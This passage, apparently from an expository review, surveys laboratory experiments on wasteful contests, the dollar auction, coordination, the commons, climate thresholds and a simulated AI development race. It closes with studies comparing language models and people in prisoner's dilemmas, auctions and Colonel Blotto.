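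With a single winner, luck hides the effect of spending, because a person may spend too much and win, or choose well and lose. Students who saw only their own results never learned to spend less. In the last 30 rounds, total spending exceeded the value of the prize in 59% of their contests, and 70% of these students ended up with less than if they had never competed. Students who could see what rivals spent could work out a better reply, and their later choices moved further toward the best reply than toward the previous winner's bid.

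How much seeing rivals' results lowers spending in winner-take-all contests may depend on the number of rounds or the size of the group. In a similar comparison by Mago and colleagues, groups of four played 20 rounds and spent 194% of the predicted amount without information about rivals and 189% with it. Fallucchi and colleagues' students played 60 rounds, and the gap between those who saw their rivals' results and those who did not widened in the second half.

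People may not reveal their spending voluntarily. In a follow-up experiment, Fallucchi and colleagues let students choose between public spending, which rivals could see after the round, and private spending, which they could not. Both cost the same and affected the chance of winning equally. The students made the vast majority of their purchases privately. Total spending was as high as when the experimenters had hidden it, although everyone would have gained if more openness had lowered it.

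### The dollar auction

In all these contests people commit their effort before they learn the result, but in an open auction a losing bidder can bid again. Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971) describes an auction for a dollar bill in which the highest bidder wins the dollar and the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes his example, in which A bids 10 cents and B bids 25. If the bidding stops there, B pays 25 cents and gets the dollar, while A pays 10 cents and gets nothing.

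A therefore has a reason to bid 30 cents, and B then has a reason to go higher. Once the two bids reach 50 and 55 cents, the auctioneer makes a profit. With the bids at 95 cents and $1, the lower bidder loses 95 cents by stopping but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05. At that point neither bidder can profit by continuing, but each may hope to lose less.

Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 that two rational bidders could avoid escalation. Suppose each has $2.50, bids go up in steps of 5 cents or more, and a bidder who can only break even drops out. In his solution, the first bidder opens at 60 cents and the other drops out at once.

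The solution comes from working backward from the budget of $2.50, a bid nobody can beat. A bidder who has already bid $1.55 and is then outbid can reach $2.50 by adding 95 cents, which is worth doing to win a dollar. A rival whose last bid was $1.50 or less would have to add at least a dollar to reach $2.50, so the rival gives up. A bid of $1.55 therefore also wins. By the same reasoning, a bidder at 60 cents would add 95 cents to reach $1.55, so a rival who has bid nothing would have to bid at least $1.55 to win a dollar and stays out. An opening bid of 60 cents therefore wins the auction and earns the first bidder 40 cents.

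The opening bid depends heavily on the exact budget. If each bidder has $2.85, the same method gives an opening bid of 95 cents, but if each has $2.90, it gives 5 cents. Real bidders rarely know each other's limits so precisely, and if they disagree about them, each may expect the other to stop bidding.

In 1989, Wolfgang Leininger reexamined when rational bidders in this game escalate and when they cooperate. The budget limit matters because, without it, there is no highest bid to reason back from. Suppose two bidders with no limit take turns, and each can raise the top bid only by 5 cents. A bidder who is behind must add 10 cents to their own bid to take the lead, which breaks even if the rival has a 10% chance of quitting at each turn. As in the war of attrition, it is an equilibrium for both to quit at that rate, however high the bids are.

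In that equilibrium the auctioneer collects 95 cents on average, but about 35% of the auctions bring in more than a dollar, and in 12% the winning bid alone is above a dollar. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, prove that no equilibrium of the original game brings in more than the prize on average, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. They also find that in some equilibria with three bidders, the lowest bidder keeps leapfrogging the other two and all three keep some of the gain, whereas a contest between two would use it all up.

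Skillman and Vernarelli (2016), in *Framing effects on bidding behavior in experimental first-price sealed-bid money auctions*, report that both bidders paid well over a dollar in Shubik's game, and that J. Keith Murnighan obtained similar results in 2002. The auctioneer thus took in more than $2 for a dollar, although no equilibrium yields more than $1 on average. The game has been popular in classrooms for decades, but classroom auctions can't show how common such overbidding is. In a class of fifty, two stubborn students can push the price up, and the other forty-eight may have seen the danger and stayed silent.

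### Money already lost

The usual explanation for these auctions is that people keep bidding because of what they have already spent. Allan Teger titled his 1980 book about the game *Too Much Invested to Quit*. Economists call unrecoverable spending a sunk cost, and letting it influence a decision about the future is the sunk-cost fallacy.

A high final price doesn't prove that bidders were influenced by sunk costs. Raising a bid from $1.95 to $2.05 costs the same 10 cents as raising one from 5 cents to 15, and the later raise is just as reasonable if the rival is equally likely to quit. Sunk costs also can't explain the overbidding that Bruner and colleagues found in contests where people bid once, before they had lost anything.

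The sunk-cost fallacy should make bidders less likely to quit as their losses grow. If past losses don't matter and the rival's chance of quitting stays the same, a bidder should be as likely to quit at $2 as at 10 cents. Augenblick's penny-auction customers became less likely to quit as they spent more. A similar pattern in dollar auctions would be hard to interpret, because people who quit easily leave early and only the stubborn remain at high prices. An experimenter could avoid this problem by assigning past losses at random, starting some pairs with bids of 5 and 10 cents and others with bids of $1.95 and $2. If past losses keep people bidding, the second group should quit less often.

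## Laboratory groups that had to hold back

Trust alone can't keep spending low in a lottery contest, but experimenters have also studied games in which a player's best reply can be to do their share. In these games, a group can reach the best joint play and stay there, as long as its members expect each other to do their share.

### Only as good as the weakest member

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University play a stag hunt with seven choices. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7. Effort here means useful work on a shared task, unlike the wasteful effort in a contest, so a high number is the cooperative choice. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times their own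 effort.

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. The students couldn't talk, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest number chosen. If all the others choose the same number, a student does best to match it, so the game has seven equilibria in which everyone makes the same choice, and everyone prefers the one at 7.

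The large groups ended up near the worst of the seven equilibria. Crawford (1991) reports in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of the students were choosing 1.

Confusion doesn't explain this. When the experimenters stopped charging for effort, 84% of students chose 7 at once, and 96% did so by the fifth round. When they brought the charge back, 84% of the same students were choosing 1 within five rounds. Their recent success together had not made them more willing to risk a high number.

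The students had reason to be cautious. Suppose a student expects that either everybody else will choose 7 or somebody will choose 1. Choosing 7 then pays better than choosing 1 only if the chance that everybody else chooses 7 is above 50%. A student with a single partner needs to be only a little over 50% sure of that partner, but a student with 14 others who decide independently must be about 95% sure of each one.

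Some of the same students went on to play in pairs for the same payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds, although they had just seen large groups fail twice. Among those who changed partners every round, choices showed no clear trend. The smaller group size therefore explains only part of the improvement. Someone who will meet the same partner again can choose a high number now to encourage that partner to choose one later, and Crawford thinks only the fixed pairs played this way.

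He explains the collapse in large groups with a simpler game with only two levels of effort. If people meet in random pairs, one cautious person affects only one partner, and high effort remains the better choice as long as more than half the population chooses it. In one big group, a single cautious person makes high effort a losing choice for everybody.

A second set of experiments supports this explanation. Payoffs depended on the group's median effort, which one person can rarely change. Groups of nine nearly always settled on their initial median within ten rounds, and a version that added groups of 27 gave similar results. Large groups can therefore sustain fairly high cooperation if they start with it and the outcome doesn't depend on the least cooperative member. Some economists go further and argue that coordination failure is the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.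 The students in the first experiment faced unusually harsh rules, since they had to stay silent and any one of about fifteen people could spoil the result.

### Meeting the same rival again

In a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the minimum-effort game, a player can gain by defecting while others cooperate, so restraint can last only if the players expect to meet again. To test this, experimenters have a computer decide at random after each round whether the game continues. The players know the probability but not which round will be the last, so they can't identify a final round in which escalation is safe.

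In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016; journal version 2018) pooled data from 15 papers of this kind, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants. Nearly all the participants played at least seven games in a row. They faced the same partner throughout a game and saw everything that partner did.

Early experiments found only a modest benefit from repetition. In 1978, Roth and Murnighan raised the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5%, and the share of people who held back in the first round rose from 19% to 36%. But their participants played only one game under each set of conditions, against a programmed opponent. The next table gives the survey's estimates of how practice would have changed the results. On the scale used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3 for joint restraint, 1 for joint escalation, 4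 for escalating alone and 0 for holding back alone. The second column shows how sure a player must be that the other will hold back until someone escalates, calculated as before.

| Chance of another round | Confidence needed | Hold back at first, game 1 | Game 7 | Game 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | Restraint can't last | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 6% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

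Beginners hold back about half the time, almost regardless of the odds of another round. The groups diverge with experience, as people learn to escalate where restraint can't last and to hold back where it can. When another round is likely, they hold back more in the opening round, and joint restraint also becomes much more common in the last round of a game.

In the seventh game, 49% of people held back at first where restraint could be an equilibrium, against 14% where it could not. In games where a player needed to be no more than 50% sure that the other would hold back, the figure was 56%. It rose to 63% by the fifteenth game, so more than a third still escalated at once.

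Much of the remaining variation depends on how much a player loses by being the only one to hold back. Two of the experiments had an 87.5% chance of another round. In one, a player got 0.33 on the scale above for holding back alone and 3.67 for escalating alone, and by the seventh game 86% held back in the first round. In the other, a player got −6 for holding back alone and 4 for escalating alone, and only about a third held back. Restraint could have lasted in both, but in the second a player needed to be at least 35% sure that the other would hold back too, compared with 5% in the first. Jervis put most weight on this payoff when he discussed arms races.

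The two economists worked on 40% of the papers they pooled, but their main results hold when they use only other people's data. A more serious limit is that each player faced a single rival and could see its every escalation. When players know how many rounds a game will last, cooperation also tends to collapse near the end, although the evidence is mixed on whether it is lower from the start.

### Promises and fines

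Groups larger than two find it harder to punish an escalation, because refusing to cooperate hurts the members who held back as well as the one who escalated. They may do better if they can talk or fine a particular member.

Suppose four people fish the same lake, and each hour of fishing earns $20 minus $1 for every hour the four fish in total. They earn the most as a group if each fishes for 2.5 hours and makes $25. If three of them do this, the fourth can earn $39 by fishing for 6.25 hours, and the others earn about $16 each. In equilibrium, each fishes for four hours and earns $16.

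The users of many fisheries, forests and irrigation systems have kept promises to hold back without an outside authority to enforce them, though political theorists often assume that people can't. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested in the laboratory whether groups could do this. They gave members of some groups only the chance to talk, once or repeatedly, and members of other groups only the chance to penalize each other. A third arrangement combined one discussion with later penalties. They concluded that self-governance is possible.

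In shared-resource experiments where members cannot talk, groups tend toward the wasteful equilibrium. Talking before each round helps a lot, even though nobody can enforce promises. Groups whose members each had 10 units of effort soon earned nearly all of the maximum joint gain, while groups whose members each had 25 units earned about 60% of it. A member with more effort in reserve can do more damage by breaking an agreement, which may explain the difference. In another experiment, with a more complex resource, groups kept doing better even after the experimenters stopped them from talking.

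Fines without talk have a weaker record. Earlier experiments had found that people cooperate more when they can pay to punish each other, but in those games each unit contributed had the same cost and benefit however much people gave. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, used a more realistic resource whose return changes with total use. Punishment did not increase cooperation or yield, whether or not people could talk, and informal agreements helped much more. One likely reason is that the best level of use is somewhere in the middle, so members can't tell who deserves a fine until the group has agreed on a level.

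Fines can still support an agreement. In one experiment, groups faced a conflict between earning as much as possible and treating members equally, and the threat of punishment discouraged people from breaking their word. But most agreements reflected a concern for equality, so the groups earned well below the maximum. Groups that talked before they could punish used few punishments, whereas groups that punished first had to overcome that history when they talked.

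Agreements also depend on what members can see. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, describes most people in these experiments as conditional cooperators, who restrain themselves if others do. When his participants could talk, they found it harder to develop rules that worked if part of what others did was hidden. But seeing more made groups use up the resource faster in the first round. A conditional cooperator who sees somebody take too much has a reason to take more too.

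### Talk among teammates and talk between rivals

In all these experiments, everyone who shared the problem could join the conversation. In *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*, Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012) studied two groups competing for a prize. As in the minimum-effort game, each group was only as strong as its least hard-working member, but effort also helped it beat the other group.

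Whether communication leads to restraint in a contest depends on who can talk to whom. Distrust among teammates had been holding spending down. When teammates could talk privately, they lost that distrust and coordinated better, so both sides competed harder and the contest became more wasteful. When the two groups could talk to each other, they spent less and kept more of the prize.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

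A group can find it easier to act together to avoid a shared disaster when everyone knows the threshold that would trigger it. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argues that the threat of catastrophe is then enough to enforce an agreement, because a country whose lapse would push the world past the threshold would suffer for it at once.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe made cooperation collapse, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no difference. Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), tested how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to cause this collapse.

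The players in the follow-up met in groups of ten for a single round. Each received €31 and could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the danger point, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

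If everyone knows that the danger point is 150, the game is a kind of stag hunt. Ten players who each buy ten cheap chips and five expensive ones reach 150 exactly, at a cost of €6 each. If the others do this, a player who leaves out one expensive chip saves 95 cents but loses €15, so no one wants to buy less. Players also don't want to be the only buyer, because one player's chips can't reach 150.

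If the players know only that the danger point lies between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the chip's buyer, and the chip also pays its buyer 5 cents. The players therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, because an expensive chip costs €1 and returns 20 cents to its buyer but €2 to the group as a whole. All ten would like everyone to buy, since each would end with €30 if they all bought every chip, compared with €16 if nobody bought any.

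A narrower range makes each chip count for more. If the range is *W* chips wide, an extra chip within it is worth

*0.05 + 15/W*

euros to its buyer. That exceeds the price of €1 only when *W* is below about 16. The results, which Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, changed near this line.

| Danger point | What a €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
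|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the chip that reaches 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Each row covers only ten groups, so 40% means four groups. Still, a fairly small amount of doubt about the danger point was enough to end cooperation. Even in the 145 to 155 range, where self-interest could have sustained full safety, most groups fell short. Talking didn't solve the problem for the uncertain groups. Across threshold experiments, people who know the danger point tend to contribute what they pledged, while people who don't know it pledge less than they propose and then contribute less than they pledged.

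Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information comes too late if it arrives partway through. Their 240 participants at the University of Western Australia played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 a round into a common account. If the account ended below the danger point, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the danger point was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of them got an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

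| What groups knew | Nash equilibrium | Best joint play | Actual average | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $120 | $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $11 | $107 | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $99 | $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $125 | $132 | $124 | 70% |

The experiment in the first two rows repeats an earlier one by Dannenberg and colleagues, which found almost the same averages, €121 and €101. In both experiments, groups that never learned the danger point gave far more than self-interest predicts and about as much as was best for them jointly. The range of possible danger points was so wide that full safety costs more than it is worth. Even a perfectly cooperative group would accept a 56% chance of disaster, so the groups' low success rate doesn't show that they failed to cooperate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's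 follow-up, the best joint play was to buy every chip when the range ran from 100 to 200, so those groups did fail to cooperate.

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on success is less certain, because with ten groups in each condition, the difference between success rates of 70% and 30% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning gave the $132 needed to be completely safe, although this would have cost just $22 a player. The wider warning made no clear difference.

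Inequality can also make cooperation harder. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues with a known danger point, the software made three poor players in each group of six give the maximum for three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. Once the players could choose, the rich still gave much less. Letting everyone announce what they meant to give greatly improved the groups' chances of success, because the rich could signal that they would make up for the poor players having less.

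*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a report on a similar game, found that committed free riders ignored what others said. Communication worked by helping cooperative players keep investing after their group had fallen behind.

### Remedies compared

The next table adds one remedy from the contest experiments, which is to divide the prize among all competitors. The figures come from different games and measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which remedy works best.

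| Remedy | Measured effect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Groups sharing a resource earned about 60% to nearly 100% of the best joint gain | When the danger point is too uncertain, when only teammates can talk, and with committed free riders |
| Visible choices | With one winner, spending fell from 166% to 113% of the predicted level (Fallucchi and colleagues) | When people copy the biggest spender or respond to others' overuse by taking more |
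| Sanctions | No gain in cooperation or yield on a shared resource (Cason and Gangadharan) | When members haven't agreed what counts as too much |
| Sharing the prize | 98% of the predicted spending, against 166% with one winner, when people saw only their own results (Fallucchi and colleagues) | When people can see rivals' earnings, which raised spending to 119%; even 98% is far above the best joint play |
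| Small groups | 90% of people in fixed pairs reached the highest effort, while 72% in groups of 14 to 16 fell to the lowest (Crawford) | When partners change every round |
| Repeated meetings | With practice, raising the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5% lifted first-round restraint from an estimated 20% to 81% (Dal Bó and Fréchette) | When players are new to the game, know which round is last, or lose heavily by holding back alone |

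## Race experiments with people and contests between language models

The models of a race to build AI depend on a choice between speed and safety, which none of the laboratory games described so far included. Fernández Domingos and Han gave that choice to participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, both companies chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps.

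The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

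Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of a setback at the end of the race, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, so three Unsafe choices in nine rounds brought a third of the maximum. During the race, each player could see both players' last moves, progress, earnings and risk.

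### What paid in the race

The next table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race for several combinations of choices.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
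| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Safe once, otherwise Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

In the 10% group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to do slightly better on average than two who always chose Safe. Both players do better by always choosing Safe together only when the maximum risk is above about 13%. At 60% and 90%, doing so was much better for both.

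If players had to make one choice for the whole race, the game would be a stag hunt at maximum risks of 60% and 90%. The formula given earlier implies that a player should choose Safe at 60% only if they are at least 68% sure that the rival will hold back, but at 90% they need to be only 3% sure. On this calculation, people should have been far more willing to choose Safe at 90%.

However, players could change their choice every round, which makes unconditional restraint easy to exploit. A player who takes one Unsafe step against a rival who never does wins the race by half a step. Over nine rounds, that player earns 8 points from the Safe rounds, 2.4 from the Unsafe one and 100 for winning. The risk of losing all these points is a ninth of the maximum. Even when the maximum is 90%, the risk is 10% and the player can expect 99 points, instead of 59 by always playing Safe, while the rival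 ends up with 8.6.

A rival who notices the step can cancel the advantage by taking one too. The two then tie, and if the maximum risk is 60%, each can expect 56 points, a little less than if neither had chosen Unsafe.

At 90%, a player can score higher by losing. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe in the other eight rounds finishes half a step behind a rival who always chooses Unsafe. Because losers face no risk of a setback, this player keeps 16.6 points, while the winner can expect only about 12. Catching up to tie would reduce the player's expected points to 7.

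Fernández Domingos and Han worked out which of four strategies is a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. At 90%, the only one was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. At 10% and 60%, players could either always choose Unsafe or start with Unsafe and then copy. Always choosing Safe was never an equilibrium, because a player can beat it by choosing Unsafe once.

### What the players did

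After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly registered the prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the results did not support it. They had also predicted that participants' attitudes to risk, measured by having each person pick one of six gambles, would be related to how often they chose Unsafe, but they found no clear link.

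Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members chose Unsafe more often, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But they took part later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference was no longer clear after the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

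After neither prediction was confirmed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. Most clearly, people tended to match their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%.

Part of this link may reflect lasting differences between pairs. If some pairs choose Unsafe often throughout the race and others rarely do, a rival's last move will predict a player's next one even if neither player reacts to the other. In their preregistered analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han gave each pair its own baseline. The link weakened and fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

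The title of their paper says that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the evidence for this is weaker still. After both players chose Safe in a round, being one step further ahead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and not significant when they left each player's first move out of the analysis. After choosing Unsafe, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. One possible reason is that choosing Unsafe had put them ahead.

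People who chose Unsafe in the first round also chose it more often later, although this link became less certain once the analysis included the other factors. Together, the factors explained little of the variation between decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are only associations, since each choice depends on what happened earlier in the race.

They also simulated a population in which players imitate successful strategies. When success strongly affects whom players imitate, Unsafe choices almost disappear at a maximum risk of 90%, but participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The simulation comes closest to the participants' behavior when success only weakly affects whom players imitate and players often switch strategies at random.

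### Who bears the harm

In this experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in many models of an AI race a disaster hurts everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among the study's limitations.

The difference can change which outcome is best. Suppose a setback to either player wiped out both players' earnings, and the two risks were independent. In the 10% group, two players who always chose Unsafe would both keep their earnings only 81% of the time. Each could expect 55 points instead of 61, so joint restraint would be better even there. A player facing an always-safe rival would still have the same incentive to take a single Unsafe step. People might be more careful when they could also wipe out someone else's earnings, but this experiment did not test that.

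The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much competition added to risk-taking. Unsafe development earned 1.4 points more per round whatever the rival did, so even players who didn't care about winning had a reason to choose it. A group racing alone toward a fixed target would have been a useful comparison.

The stakes were small, and only 340 of the 471 people recruited finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of their understanding of the rules. Real races involve more competitors and last longer, and companies also have to think about their reputations and regulators.

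Earlier experiments on tournaments give more support to the idea that people take risks when they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han summarize them as showing that people often take greater risks when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes most of the prize. Suppose a competitor is 10 points behind before the last round, and both sides can safely add 5. If the competitor plays safe, they will lose. A gamble that adds 20 points one time in five and nothing otherwise adds only 4 on average, but it wins the tournament 20% of the time, so a competitor who gets nothing for second place has no reason to refuse it.

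The effect varies between studies, depending on the rules, people's gender and whether they won or lost earlier contests. Few of these experiments resemble a technology race, in which the risky choice speeds up progress while the danger accumulates. The closest one that Fernández Domingos and Han mention is Zizzo's 2002 experiment, in which people competed in a repeated patent race without knowing how the technology would turn out.

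### Language models as players

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play many of the same games. A researcher describes the rules in a written prompt and the model replies with a move, so running thousands of games costs little. Some researchers use models in place of human volunteers. Others want to know how models will behave when people let them bargain or buy things on their own.

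Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The games included ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, one with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. The prompt stated the number of rounds, listed all previous moves and gave the choices neutral names, such as J and F. In games of this kind, GPT-5 Nano held back 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People hold back about 37% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas played once, according to a review that Affonso cites.

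The two models faced different opponents, however. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, such as always escalating or copying the other player's last move, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. If a model reacts to its opponent's moves, how often it holds back will depend on the opponent it faces.

Affonso also reports how models responded to an opponent's last move, which makes for a fairer comparison.

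| Model | Held back after the opponent held back | Held back after the opponent escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14% | 22% |

At these rates, Claude Opus 4.6 would hold back more than 90% of the time against an opponent that always held back, but only about 14% of the time against one that always escalated. GPT-5 Nano would escalate almost every time against either, so the size of the gap between the two models depends on the opponent.

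Models also differed in the last round, when an opponent can no longer punish an escalation. Gemini 3 Pro held back 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still held back 57% of the time in the tenth, while 10 to 20% of people do so in comparable experiments. Affonso suggests that Claude models may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but notes that they may simply not reason that an escalation in the last round can't be punished.

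### New versions and new wording

How often a model holds back in these games can change greatly from one version to the next, so a result for one version is a poor guide to the next. The rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. All four were in the group of models that played against one another, so a change of opponents doesn't explain these shifts.

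The comparison between small and large models is less reliable. Anthropic's small Haiku models held back about 40% of the time and its larger ones about 70%. Affonso takes this as a sign that more capable Claude models cooperate more, but only the Haiku models had played against other models.

Models' behavior also differs from game to game. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compares four families of models with people. When they could divide a sum of money as they liked, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people did. But in a game where players could contribute to a fund that benefited everyone, DeepSeek contributed more than people and Qwen contributed less. According to Teo's review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Akata and colleagues found in 2025 that models did well in repeated games that reward self-interest and worse in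 games that required coordination.

A generous move can also have a selfish motive. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, studied language models in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The models' choices depended on the amount at stake and on whether the other player was a person or an AI. Some models made offers that looked altruistic, but their written reasoning reflected the risk that the other player would refuse.

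The wording of the prompt also affects how models play, although researchers have tested this less thoroughly. Teo lists a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari in which models played differently depending on how the prompt framed the game. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the model's personality, but did not do so on a large scale, so his figures describe models that were given only the rules. A company using a model as a negotiator will usually give it a role and a goal as well.

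### Auctions and markets

Auctions offer a clearer test of whether models can stand in for people, because economists know a lot about how people bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. It is safest to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, but people tend to bid more. A higher bid may make you pay more than the item is worth, and a lower one may lose you a bargain.

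In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared five models with human results they reconstructed from published experiments. People tend to overbid in second-price auctions, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to do the same. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid too little. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the theoretically optimal amount.

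The models were better at showing which kinds of auction people find hard. People's bids are further from the theoretical ones in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, than in second-price auctions. The same was true of bids by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-5-mini made too few mistakes to compare, and the order of difficulty for Llama-3-8B was the reverse of the human one.

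Language models also responded to some rule changes as people do. In a simulated online marketplace, GPT-4o bidders placed 63% of their decisive bids in the last period when the closing time was fixed, and 7% when a late bid extended the auction. Bidders on eBay and early Amazon responded to these two rules in the same direction. Shah and colleagues conclude that models can help a designer decide which auction rules to study further, but can't predict how large people's mistakes will be, or even whether people will bid too much or too little.

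Simulated players also tend to differ from one another less than people do. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), people and models set reserve prices, the lowest prices a seller will accept. People used the full range from 0 to 100, while the models never went above 80. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models traded an asset at prices close to its underlying value and seldom produced the booms and crashes common in experiments with human traders.

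This is a serious weakness in a simulation of escalation, because a few extreme players can determine the result, as they did in Hofstadter's Luring Lottery. A simulation could reproduce the average player accurately and still fail to reproduce the extreme ones.

### A contest over nine states

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) had people and models compete at Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed budget among several battlefields. In their version, two presidential candidates each divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. Every entry played every other entry once.

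An even split is easy to beat. A candidate who makes 20 trips to each of five states and ignores the rest beats one who makes about 11 to each of the nine, by five states to four. In the largest tournament, which had 207 human entries and 207 from models, 27% of the models' entries were split almost evenly, compared with 7% of people's. About half the people concentrated on five states, and many of the best entries also included a few trips to the other states in case opponents had ignored them.

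People took all of the top ten places. The published scores imply that the average human entry won about 58% of its matches and the average model entry 42%. But the models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 won between 65% and 71%, more than the average human entry. The best human entry won 86%.

The people were volunteers who found the contest on YouTube and social media. Many had a background in mathematics, science or economics, so they may have been unusually good at this kind of puzzle. The models were those available in late 2025, and the ranking may not hold for newer ones. The game doesn't test restraint, because unused trips had no value and nobody could use more than 100.

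### The missing contest experiments

The auction and Blotto results don't show whether models overspend in a lottery contest, as people usually do. Teo's review covers fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games, none of which involves a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction. Teo relied heavily on abstracts and may have missed one. No such comparison seems to have been published since the review appeared in May 2026. Affonso's 38 games include an all-pay auction, but his main results combine it with three other games in a single competitiveness score.

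Teo predicts that models will play well-known games much as textbooks recommend, because they can draw on solutions in their training text. On this view, people deviate from the textbook answer because they can't do all the calculations. If Teo is right, models in a lottery contest should spend about the equilibrium amount instead of overbidding.

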